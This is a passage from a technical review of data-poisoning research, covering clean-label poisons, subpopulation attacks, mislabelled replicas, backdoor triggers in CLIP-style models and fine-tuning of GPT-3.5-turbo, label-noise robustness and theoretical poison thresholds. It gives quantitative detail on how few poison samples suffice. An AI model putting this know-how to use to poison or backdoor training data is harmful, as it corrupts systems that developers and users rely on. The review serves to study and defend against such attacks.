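Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how closely clean-label poisons depend on the exact target image. They left the poison samples unchanged and mirrored the target before testing the network:

| Method | Success on the original target | Success on the mirrored target |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 7% |
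| Convex polytope | 88% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. The fall may be smaller for the polytope attack because surrounding the target leaves more room for its features to move, though the two attacks also used different networks and numbers of poison samples.

Mislabelled copies would probably not fail as badly. The networks in this test did not train on mirrored images, so a mirrored target could have had quite different features from the original. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added flips and crops to the networks' earlier training and used a more common training method, feature collision succeeded on only 51% of targets, even without mirroring. But the 16 replicas in the ship experiment had a very large effect despite random flips and crops.

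The two kinds of poison also resemble the target for different reasons. In a feature collision, an altered frog image matches an airplane image only because the attacker has adjusted the frog's pixels to imitate that airplane's features in a particular network. Mirroring the airplane changes its features, and the match may disappear. A mislabelled copy of the airplane shows the same object, so a network that recognises mirrored airplanes should produce similar features for the copy and the mirrored target. A network trained without flipped images might not, and mislabelled copies could then lose much of their effect too.

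The success rates also count only flips to the intended label, so the fall from 92% to 7% could overstate how much the effect on the correct label's probability shrank.

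## Can mislabelled images lower the probability for a whole group of inputs?

Wrong labels on some images in a group can change a network's predictions for other images in the group that it has never seen. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know in advance which images the classifier will get wrong, and only needs to mislabel other images that the network processes in a similar way.

### How the effect reaches unseen members

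The one-step formula from the earlier section explains this if it is summed over all the training images in the group. With two categories, the log-odds of an unseen member T change by roughly

2η × [sum of κ(1 − p) over clean members − sum of κp over mislabelled members]

Here η is the learning rate, p is each training image's current correct-label probability, and κ is its similarity to T. A mislabelled member is usually less similar to T than an exact copy would be, but the members' effects on T add up. If each of 126 mislabelled members has a tenth of the similarity of an exact copy, together they initially affect T about as much as 13 copies.

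The clean members have the opposite effect. If all members are equally similar to T, the two sums balance at the probability given by the mixture formula. Images outside the group are less similar to the poison samples and resemble more clean images, so their predictions should change less.

### Groups from annotations and groups from features

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested this on photographs. They define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another by some distance measure, and they used two methods to find such sets.

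The first method groups images by annotations other than the labels the network learns. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the network learned to predict gender, and each combination of race and age range formed a group. The second method needs no such annotations. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network, compressed its last-layer features for each image to ten numbers, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the images into 100 groups.

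They split each dataset into training, auxiliary and test images. The simulated attacker had access only to the auxiliary images, and used them to find the groups and to supply the poison samples. If a group had m members in the clean training set, the attacker added αm mislabelled others, so α is the local poison ratio, provided that the network treats the group as a unit. The attacker gave all the poison samples in a group the same wrong label, the one with the highest loss. With ten categories, a more plausible wrong label might have flipped more predictions.

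The main measure was the rise in the error rate on test images from the group. These are the results for groups found by clustering, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | Groups | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network trained from scratch | Worst | 23.6 | 34.8 | 53.5 |
| | Average of worst ten | 13.6 | 29.7 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained VGG-16, all layers retrained | Worst | 42.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
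| | Average of worst ten | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| UTKFace, pretrained VGG-16, last layer retrained | Worst | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| | Average of worst ten | 7.3 | 12.8 | 29.4 |
| UTKFace, pretrained VGG-16, all layers retrained | Worst | 28.6 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| | Average of worst ten | 21.8 | 32.9 | 40.5 |

In the best-known result, 126 mislabelled images, or about 0.5% of the 25,000 clean training images, raised the error rate in one CIFAR-10 group by 74 points. The paper's introduction describes this as an error rate of 74%, but the detailed results show that it is the increase. (They also list an average group size of 144, perhaps because the worst group was not the same at every α.) In UTKFace, 29 mislabelled images, about 0.4% of the training set, raised the error rate in one group by 50 points. A group of that size would have only about 25 test images, so each one changes the error rate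 by about 4 points.

These best cases probably overstate the usual effect. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the groups by the rise they measured on the test images, so chance partly determined which groups ranked highest. Even the averages cover only the worst ten of about 100 groups, not all of them. In another selection of ten UTKFace groups, used for a different comparison, the average rise at α = 1 was 23.5 points instead of 32.9.

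The mixture formula helps to interpret the table. A network that always chose the most common label in a group would make almost no extra errors at α = 0.5 and would misclassify nearly the whole group at α = 2. A network that reproduced the label frequencies would misclassify about 33%, 50% and 67% of the group at the three ratios. The measured averages look more like the second pattern, with many errors at α = 0.5 and many correct predictions at α = 2, and no group fell to zero accuracy. But members of a group can also differ in how easily their predictions flip, which would make errors rise gradually in a similar way.

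Jagielski and colleagues counted only wrong predictions. The correct label's probability may also have dropped a lot for members of the group that the classifier still got right, so the table probably leaves out part of the effect.

### Errors outside the group

At α = 1, attacks on the five worst CIFAR-10 groups raised the error on all other test images by an average of 1.4 points in the small network and 1.3 in VGG-16. For UTKFace, the average increase was 0.3 points when only the last layer was retrained and 2.9 when all layers were.

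A small rise in the error rate outside the group can add more errors than a large rise inside it. The five worst CIFAR-10 groups for VGG-16 had about 181 training images each, equivalent to about 72 of the 10,000 test images. An average rise of 61.6 points in such a group adds about 45 errors, while a rise of 1.3 points among the remaining test images adds about 129. Some of the errors outside the group may come from ordinary variation between training runs, since accuracy outside the group rose by 0.29 points in one test on film reviews.

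### The network's own groups matter most

Clusters based on the network's features were easier to attack than clusters based on pixels. In the small CIFAR-10 network, the average rise for the five worst groups was 18.7 points with pixel clusters and 32.7 with last-layer clusters, increasing almost steadily with layer depth. When Jagielski and colleagues used features from a different network, ResNet-50, to attack VGG-16, the average rise for the ten worst groups was only about 16 points. That figure hardly changed between α = 0.5 and α = 2, so it is unclear how much of the rise the wrong labels caused.

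Annotated groups were also harder to attack than clusters. When only the last layer of the UTKFace network was retrained, the average rise across the ten worst-affected annotated groups was 14.4 points at α = 2, about half the figure for clusters. Accuracy fell by 40 points, from 100% to 60%, for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, but by only 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45.

Clean-label poisons also work better on targets from a single cluster. Jagielski and colleagues used the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues to attack 30 targets at once by altering 500 CIFAR-10 training images. On average, 13.4% of the targets flipped when they all came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random images from one category.

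### Probabilities for groups of faces

Chaudhari and colleagues used probabilities instead of predicted labels in their privacy attack on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They trained 18-layer networks and added mislabelled pictures from a chosen group. The attacker then used the probabilities for other pictures from that group to judge which of two shares of the clean data it made up. The last three columns show how often the attacker was right at each poison share:

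| Group | Possible shares | What the network predicts | No poison | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% or 70% | Smiling | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Older people | 25% or 60% | Smiling | 57% | 99% | 99% |
| People wearing earrings | 15% or 40% | Gender | 40% | 73% | 79% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the attack was close to useless without poison. The results show that the wrong labels changed the probabilities for other members of the group, and that the size of the change depended on the size of the group. Chaudhari and colleagues reported only the attacker's success rate, so the results don't show how large the changes were.

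Their theorem gives a rough estimate of the drop in probability. Suppose half the men in the clean data are smiling and the network starts with a correct-label probability of 0.95. A poison share of 5% should lower this to about 0.70 if men make up 30% of the data and 0.83 if they make up 70%. Neither drop would change the predicted label.

The theorem predicts a similar gap for earrings if nearly everyone wearing them is a woman, yet the attack did much worse. One possible reason is that a network learning to recognise gender gains little from treating women with earrings as a separate group. The wrong labels would then lower the probability for women in general, by an amount only weakly related to how many of them wear earrings.

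### Does a wider group suffer less?

The mixture formula implies that a fixed number of wrong labels has less effect in a larger group. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) reports that relabelling gradually became less effective as the group grew, and much less effective when the group was the whole population. The paper attributes relabelling's success in small groups to "locality", meaning that the wrong labels mainly affect nearby examples.

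This evidence is limited because it includes no figures for the decline and comes from linear classifiers trained on the Adult census records. It does include figures for individual groups. In six tests, adding between 1,179 and 1,649 group members with reversed labels (equal to 7.5–10.5% of the training set's size) cut accuracy within the group from 100% to between 2.8% and 31.4%.

If the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the group's size, the mixture formula predicts that the probability of the correct label falls by the same amount for large and small groups. Jagielski and colleagues found roughly this when they divided the data into 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters.

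The smallest annotated groups can be the hardest to affect. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict gender from 162,770 CelebA photographs. They defined groups by hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and build, with between 226 and 60,026 training images in each. They relabelled existing images rather than adding new ones, so at α = 2, two thirds of the group had the wrong label. Even at high ratios, the error in the smallest groups rose by only about 9 percentage points on average.

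A likely explanation is that the network did not distinguish these small groups from similar people. The smallest group contained 226 slim, older, blond people with pale skin and no beard. At α = 2, about 151 of them had the wrong label and 75 the right one. Another 3,311 people had the same features except pale skin. If the network ignored skin tone, the local poison ratio would be 151/(75 + 3,311), or about 0.04, instead of 2. The correct-label probability would then fall by only about 4% of its value.

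### Larger networks

Gupta and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers (11, 26 and 45 million weights). Averaged over the CelebA groups, the largest network suffered the same damage as the smallest at α = 1 and 22% more at α = 2. At α = 2, the networks differed by only about one percentage point for the largest groups, and most of the variation was in medium-sized groups, of which there were few.

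The pattern was stronger in other kinds of data. At α = 2, the damage was 45% greater in the largest models than in the smallest on internet comments, and 89% greater on the Adult records. In one group of 314 comments, the error rose by 2 points in a very small language model and by 82 in a larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the pattern is weaker in images because a network has to infer attributes such as age from the pixels, while the Adult records include them.

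Jagielski and colleagues suggest that model size has an effect because larger models make more local decisions. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every member of a group whichever label is most common in that group. They prove that such a classifier is easy to poison, because adding a mislabelled copy of each member of the smallest group creates a tie between labels. With n training examples in k groups, this takes at most n/k copies. Real networks behave only partly like this, and a large network could instead memorise the wrong labels as exceptions without changing its predictions for the rest of the group.

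Jagielski and colleagues also found more damage in their larger networks, but the larger and smaller networks also differed in pretraining or in how many layers the researchers retrained. Random variation makes such comparisons even harder. Suya and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with some of the 1s mislabelled. When they changed only the starting weights, the error rate for 1s varied widely.

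### Why equally large groups differ

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that predict how easy a group is to attack. They attacked linear classifiers, targeting 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional data and 2,736 in the Adult records. Their attacks could choose both the features and labels of the poison samples. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poison samples that made the classifier get at least half the group wrong, divided by the size of the clean training set.

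Groups were much easier to attack when a classifier could get them wrong with only a small increase in loss on the clean data. Rose and colleagues measured this increase by looking for a classifier that misclassified at least half the group but had as low a loss as possible on the whole clean training set, then subtracting the clean model's loss on that set. The group's size, the clean model's accuracy on the group, and its loss on the group did not, on their own, correlate strongly with how hard the group was to attack.

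The reason is easiest to see with a straight boundary between two categories. The boundary can move past a group at the edge of its category without affecting many other points. If other members of the category surround the group, the same move misclassifies them too, and training on their correct labels counteracts it. In one artificial dataset with well-separated categories, the difficulty ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. Two of its groups were similar in size and distance from the boundary, and both had perfect clean accuracy, but one needed twice as many poison samples as the other.

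A deep network can bend its decision boundary around a group, so making it misclassify only that group should often be easier than with a linear classifier. Rose and colleagues did not test images or deep networks, but their explanation fits the results for faces, where groups that the network already separated from the rest were easier to attack.

### Why harm to a rare class hardly shows

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by the class's share of the test set. If a class makes up a share β and its accuracy falls from a to b while all other predictions stay the same, overall accuracy falls by

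β × (a − b)

The drop in overall accuracy can't exceed β, the class's share of the test images, however badly the classifier does on that class. In CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the images, misclassifying a whole class would be obvious. If a class makes up only 1% of the images, misclassifying all of it would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

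*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) gives an example using about 9,600 sound recordings of passing vehicles, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, about 26% of the trucks in the training set, and trained a network on pictures of the sound frequencies. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of test trucks as cars, compared with almost none when trained without the wrong labels. Overall accuracy was 87.6% in both cases.

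The unchanged accuracy is puzzling, because losing the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points if the clean network had recognised nearly all of them. Either the clean network already mistook many trucks for something other than cars, or the network trained on mislabelled images happened to do better on other vehicles. A network that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%, so 87.6% is weak evidence of how well the network recognised the rarer vehicles.

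The size of the effect is also doubtful. With 48 wrong labels and about 134 correct ones, the mixture formula gives trucks a correct-label probability of about 0.74, so most predictions should stay the same. Dahme also lists a test with 192 relabelled trucks, although the training set contained only about 182.

The bound does not depend on these results, but it covers only the damage within the class. Wrong labels can also cause errors in other classes, as they apparently did in CIFAR-10, and these can lower overall accuracy by more than β. Listing the accuracy for each class would reveal the drop in accuracy on trucks. It might not reveal damage to a cluster within a class, because a cluster that makes up a tenth of its class can lower the class's accuracy by at most 10 points.

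## Does the share or the number of mislabelled samples matter more?

According to the mixture formula, how far a target's correct-label probability falls depends on r, the local ratio of mislabelled to clean data. Neither the share nor the number of mislabelled samples determines this fall by itself, and which of them better predicts r depends on the rest of the dataset.

### A dataset that grows tenfold

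Take the earlier example in which 100 mislabelled images fall among 200 of the 50,000 clean ones and lower the correct-label probability there from 0.99 to 0.66. If the clean dataset then grows to 500,000 images, the outcome depends on what the new images show:

| New images | Clean images near the target | Probability with 100 wrong labels | Wrong labels needed for 0.66 | Their share of the training set |
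|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 2,000 | 0.94 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Nothing like the target | 200 | 0.66 | 100 | 0.02% |

If a dataset grows but its mix of images stays the same, the same share of wrong labels has the same effect. If the added images are unrelated to the target, the effect depends on the number of wrong labels instead. Most real datasets probably grow in a way that falls between these two cases.

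For replicas of the target, the number is probably a better guide than the share, even if the training set grows with the same mix of images. In the ship experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the other ships together gave the correct label less support than 0.4 correctly labelled copies of the target would have. If ten times as many ships gave ten times the support, they would still count for less than 4 copies, so 16 mislabelled replicas would lower the correct label's probability in non-member models to at most 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2.

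A small share of the whole dataset can also be a large share of one category. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls 10% of one category in a dataset with 1,000 categories controls only 0.01% of the data.

### Experiments that varied the dataset size

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are the success rates of four attacks:

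| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Each row would be roughly flat if only the share mattered, and no row would fall if only the number mattered. The four attacks used different networks and training methods, but there was also no consistent trend in a second test that used the same set-up for all of them.

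These attacks all rely on altered images rather than visibly wrong labels, and their success depends partly on how well the alterations still work after the network has trained on more data. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to compare attacks by share alone, but weak evidence about mislabelled images.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the number of poison samples in a training set of fixed size. With 2,500 images and a network that the attacker knew, feature collision succeeded in 23% of trials with 50 poison samples, 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. The convex polytope attack's success rate rose only from 24% to 49%, and neither backdoor attack succeeded in more than 10% of trials.

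More recent work on CIFAR-10 suggests that the effect of extra poison samples levels off. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, clean-label attacks are easy at a poison share of 1%, and the differences between targets matter more at smaller shares.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested much larger datasets. They trained networks like CLIP on captioned images, some of which had a small checkerboard patch and a caption for the wrong category. With 300 such pictures, the backdoor worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 or 3 million image-caption pairs, although their share of the dataset fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it worked well up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

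These were backdoors, so the results don't show how an unaltered target would respond. They do fit the case in which the new images are unrelated to the target. Ordinary photographs almost never contain the patch, so adding more of them hardly changes the local ratio for images that do. The mixture formula doesn't explain why 75 pictures became too few. Perhaps a network training on a larger dataset processes many more other images between two appearances of the same poison sample and partly unlearns it.

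Carlini and Terzis also attacked single, unaltered images by pairing them with captions for a wrong category, which is closer to adding mislabelled replicas. Three poison samples among 3 million pairs produced the intended wrong answer in 40% of models. Fifteen among 15 million did so in 20%, although the share was the same and the number was five times as large. But the two datasets came from different sources, so the difference may not be due to their size.

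Results for text models are similar. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poison samples were enough for an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo to succeed more than 80% of the time, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew a hundredfold. The number needed also depended on the learning rate. With 1,000 training samples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90.

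### Wrong labels scattered at random

Networks can tolerate very high shares of wrong labels if the errors are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled training image and added many more with random labels, some of which were correct by chance:

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Labels that are correct | Test accuracy of the best network |
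|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (correct label among the top five) |

Rolnick and colleagues reported accuracy, so their results show that the predicted label usually stayed correct, but not how far the probability of the correct label fell. A network that matched the label frequencies on MNIST would give the correct label a probability of about 0.11 and each wrong one about 0.10. It would nearly always be right, but with very little confidence.

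Such a narrow lead is enough because the network learns from many similar images at once. If an MNIST image has 100 random labels in addition to its original correct one, it has on average 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong one. Each count has a standard deviation of about 3, so a wrong label is often the most common one for that image. For 1,000 similar images together, the averages are 11,000 and 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 95, so the correct label is almost certain to be the most common.

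This also explains why the number of clean images matters at a fixed share of wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needed about 2,000 clean MNIST labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. Across their tests, the required number of clean labels grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels. A network trained on a larger dataset can therefore tolerate a higher share of random errors. A larger dataset does not help against wrong labels near a target if their number grows in proportion to the clean images there, because r stays the same.

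The theory of learning with two categories leads to a similar conclusion. If every label has the same probability η of being wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of e disagrees with a fraction η + (1−2η)e of the recorded labels. As long as η is below one half, the classifier with the lowest true error rate also has the lowest expected disagreement. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this preserved order as the reason a learner can still choose the classifier that best fits the recorded labels. But the differences between classifiers become harder to detect. At η = 0.4, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 41% and 42% of the labels. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many samples. If the errors are concentrated near a target, η can exceed one half there even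 if it is close to zero on average.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, repeated this kind of test with one random wrong label for each correct one:

| Dataset | Accuracy without wrong labels | Accuracy with 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 categories | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 64.5% | 45.9% |
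| ImageNet, all 1,000 categories | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Peng and Jin attribute the result for the full ImageNet to its 1.28 million correct labels. They attribute the slight rise to the extra training they gave networks with more wrong labels. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell further with 100 categories than with 10.

They also measured the gradients of individual examples at the start of training. Gradients from correctly labelled examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 with one another, while those from randomly mislabelled examples had a similarity of about zero and so partly cancelled out. Systematic errors do not cancel in this way, and accuracy collapsed when Peng and Jin mislabelled images systematically.

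Rolnick and colleagues found a milder version of this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Favouring particular wrong labels made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. The damage also depended on which images had the wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and randomly labelled white noise did almost none.

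Tolerance also varies with the dataset and the loss function. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) reports that accuracy on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, stayed stable with up to 40% wrong labels for most of the loss functions tested. With mean absolute error, however, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 48.8% when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

### The same number of wrong labels, concentrated

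*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares equal numbers of scattered and concentrated wrong labels. Each training set had 8,000 images from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. In one test, 5% of the images (400) had random wrong labels. In the other, 400 images had a small white square in one corner and all had the same chosen label.

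| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy lost, random labels | Accuracy lost, white square | Test images with the square given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.4 points | None | 98.6% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.6 points | None | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.7 points | 96.7% |
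| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 5.2 points | 0.5 points | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.7 points | None | 99.2% |

The white square makes the poison samples similar to one another and unlike nearly all the clean images, so r is very high for any test image that contains it. The study used no neural networks. It also used only one random seed, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance, but the contrast is far too large for chance to matter.

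An attacker can also concentrate wrong labels without a trigger. Jagielski and colleagues used 126 mislabelled images to raise the error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 images by 74 points. The same number of wrong labels spread at random over the whole dataset would probably have had no measurable effect.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit, specific to each target, on how much poison any learning method can tolerate. Let n be the smallest number of clean training samples from which some method can reliably predict the target's label. They conjecture that, for a training set of N samples, an attacker can reduce any method to guessing by adding or removing about N/n samples, up to a constant factor. The idea is that a random selection of n samples would then usually contain some poison.

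This dose is about 1/n of the training set, whatever N is. If n is 500 and the constant factor is 1, the dose is 100 samples in a training set of 50,000 and, with the same mix of images, 1,000 in one of 500,000. If the added images are instead unrelated to the target, useful images are only a tenth as common, so n could rise to about 5,000 and the dose would stay at 100. The conjecture therefore agrees with the mixture formula in both cases.

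Wang and colleagues prove it for three simplified problems:

| Problem | Clean samples needed | Poison share that defeats any method |
|---|---|---|
| The method can already sort images into k categories but doesn't know which label belongs to each | About k | About 1/k |
| There are m unrelated inputs, and the method has to memorise the label of each | About m | About 1/m |
| Each of k categories is a bell-shaped cluster | About k/Δ | About Δ/k |

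In the memorisation problem, the training set contains N/m copies of each input on average, so the dose is about one poison sample per clean copy of the target, a local poison ratio of about 1. The mixture formula also predicts a flip at this ratio if all the wrong labels agree.

In the problem with clusters, Δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much closer the target is to the centre of its own cluster than to the next nearest centre. Δ is about 0.38 if the difference is one standard deviation and about 0.04 if it is a tenth of that, so a target with the smaller difference would need roughly a tenth as much poison.

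The proof for clusters compares the true data distribution with a similar one in which the target has a different label. If the two distributions differ by a fraction δ, a method needs at least about 1/δ samples to tell them apart. But an attacker can make data from one look like data from the other by changing a fraction δ of the samples.

The conjecture assumes a powerful attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them. It also concerns the best possible method, so an ordinary network may fail with far fewer mislabelled samples. Ignoring the constant factor, sixteen replicas among 25,000 clean images would equal N/n only if the best method needed about 1,600 images to recognise the ship. The conjecture gives only the order of magnitude at which prediction becomes guesswork, so it leaves open whether the probability falls gradually or suddenly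 before that point.

### A threshold for reaching particular weights

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the weights an attacker wants the trained model to have. Training can settle on those weights only if the gradients of the clean and poison data cancel out there. For logistic regression with two categories, this requires

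poison samples / clean samples ≥ (w · g) / 0.278

Here w is the desired set of weights and g is the average gradient of the clean data's loss at those weights. The term w · g is the sum of each weight multiplied by its slope. If it is negative, the threshold is zero. The constant comes from a limit on how much each poison sample can contribute. If the desired model gives the sample's label a lead of t in log-odds, the contribution is t/(1+e^t), which never exceeds 0.278. If w · g is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs at least one poison sample for every two clean ones.

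Least-squares regression has no such threshold. The error on a poison sample can be as large as the attacker likes, so even a tiny share of poison samples can produce any weights.

This threshold is a ratio, so the number of poison samples grows with the dataset if the mix of clean data stays the same. In a small artificial problem, logistic regression went from perfect accuracy to zero once the ratio passed the threshold. Accuracy fell less abruptly in tests on images:

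| Poison samples per 100 clean samples | 3 | 10 | 100 | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression: accuracy lost | 23.0 points | 63.8 points | 67.0 points | 69.7 points (115 per 100) |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network: accuracy lost | 13.7 points | 16.4 points | 18.3 points | 20.0 points (129 per 100) |

Most of the damage occurred far below the threshold, because a model can do badly without reaching the exact weights the attacker chose. The thresholds here use the two-category formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The limit they prove for ten categories is about a quarter as high, and for neural networks, meeting it is necessary but not sufficient to reach the chosen weights.

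Their attack changed images but not labels, to lower overall accuracy. Making the model misclassify a single target may take far less poison. The average gradient is zero at the clean model's weights, so the threshold is low for weights close to them. With some of those weights, the model may misclassify the target while most of its other predictions stay the same.

### A model in which damage grows gradually

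In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how a model's average performance on clean data worsens as the poison share ε increases. They prove that the damage is normally proportional to ε² if the loss changes smoothly and has a well-defined minimum. The weights move in proportion to ε, but a small movement near the minimum has little effect on the average loss.

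The same reasoning suggests that the effect on a single target image should be proportional to the poison share ε, because the weights that minimise the average loss usually don't minimise the loss on that image. Cutting the share to a tenth would then cut the average damage to a hundredth, but the effect on the target only to a tenth. This would help to explain how the probability for a target's correct label can fall while overall performance hardly changes. However, large networks that fit all their training labels may not have the well-defined minimum that the proof requires.

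Halder and colleagues found that when language models were trained on randomly corrupted text, the damage was roughly proportional to a fractional power of ε, rather than to its square. The exponent changed with model size and training time. To show how this could happen, they built an exactly solvable version of linear regression. Its data contain rare, extreme values, which the training method caps to limit the influence of poison. A higher cap preserves more useful information from the clean data but also gives the poison more influence.

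In this model, the effect of the poison share ε depends on how much data there is for each feature. The parameter q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. When ε is small, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) with a fixed number of samples per feature, and to ε^(2−2/q) with abundant data for every feature. If q is 4, cutting ε to a tenth reduces the damage to about 22% of its original level in the first case and 3% in the second.

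Each sample in the model concerns only one feature, so a feature is a little like the neighbourhood of a target. Suppose the poison share is 0.1%. With one sample per feature on average, only about one feature in a thousand receives a poison sample, but that feature has about as many poison samples as clean ones. With 1,000 samples per feature, a typical feature receives one poison sample and 999 clean ones. The share is the same in both cases, but the ratio of poison to clean samples in an affected feature differs by a factor of about 1,000.

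The damage in this model grows gradually, with no threshold. The model measures damage as an average over clean data in a regression problem, where there is no predicted label to flip. For one target in an image classifier, the mixture formula predicts that the correct label's probability falls smoothly as r rises, but that the predicted label changes abruptly once a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one.

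## How few wrong labels can flip a prediction?

For any target and training method, there is a smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to flip the prediction. Nobody can find it by trying every set of labels, because there are about 1.25 billion ways to choose just two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Researchers instead put upper and lower bounds on it. If changing 35 particular labels flips the prediction, the smallest number is at most 35, an upper bound. If a proof, called a certificate, shows that changing 20 or fewer labels can't flip it, the smallest number is at least 21, a lower bound.

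The two bounds apply to the same number only if they concern the same target and training method, which is rare for images. Searches for small sets of labels have mostly used ordinary classifiers, while the strongest certificates cover classifiers whose design makes a proof possible.

### Relabelling the most influential images

Ilyas and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for small sets of training labels that would flip a prediction if changed. They took 300 test images, 30 from each category, and ranked the training images for each one by datamodel weight, their estimate of how much a training image raises the test image's margin. They chose the wrong label by finding the incorrect category with the highest average score for the test image across about 10,000 networks trained without altered labels. They gave this label to between 2 and 256 of the top-ranked training images and trained 20 nine-layer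 networks on each altered training set. They then interpolated between the tested counts to estimate how many wrong labels would bring the test image's average margin to zero.

For half of the test images, relabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. That is 0.07% of the training set, or 0.7% of one category if all 35 come from the target's own category, as the highest-ranked images usually do. Removing images instead of relabelling them took roughly six or seven times as many. The paper gives two figures for how many removals were enough for half of the test images, under 200 in one place and up to 250 in another.

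The figure of 35 is an estimate and could be somewhat too low. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the estimated number of images and retrained, only 67% of the targets had a negative average margin. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, so they added 20% to all their removal estimates. They don't describe a separate check for relabelling. Their networks also misclassify about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images without any changes, and if the sample includes such images, the median for correctly classified targets is a little higher. The figure could also be too high, because datamodel weights measure the effect of correctly labelled images, and a ranking made specifically for relabelling might give smaller sets.

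An average margin of zero also doesn't mean that exactly half of the networks misclassify the target, because a few very negative margins can cancel out many slightly positive ones.

An attacker who can add images may need far fewer than 35, as the results for replicas in *Chameleon* suggest.

### Why relabelling takes fewer changes than removal

Removing a training image takes away its support for the correct label, and relabelling it also gives support to a rival label. Suppose a simple classifier adds up points from the training images, and the correct label leads by 60. Ten images contribute 3 points each to this lead, and another sixty contribute half a point each. Relabelling an image moves its points to the rival, which reduces the lead by twice the image's contribution. Relabelling the top ten images therefore reduces the lead to zero. Removing those ten reduces it by only 30, so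 the attacker would have to remove the other sixty as well.

In this example, removal takes seven times as many changes as relabelling. The ratio would be two if every image contributed equally, so it depends on how concentrated the support is.

Cross-entropy training adds a second reason why relabelling an image has more effect than removing it. As explained earlier, removing a correctly labelled image has an effect proportional to 1 minus the probability of its label, while relabelling it has an effect proportional to 1. If a logistic regression model gives a training image's true label a probability of 0.9, relabelling the image should have about ten times the effect of removing it. Either reason could account for the ratio of six or seven in CIFAR-10, and the experiment does not separate them.

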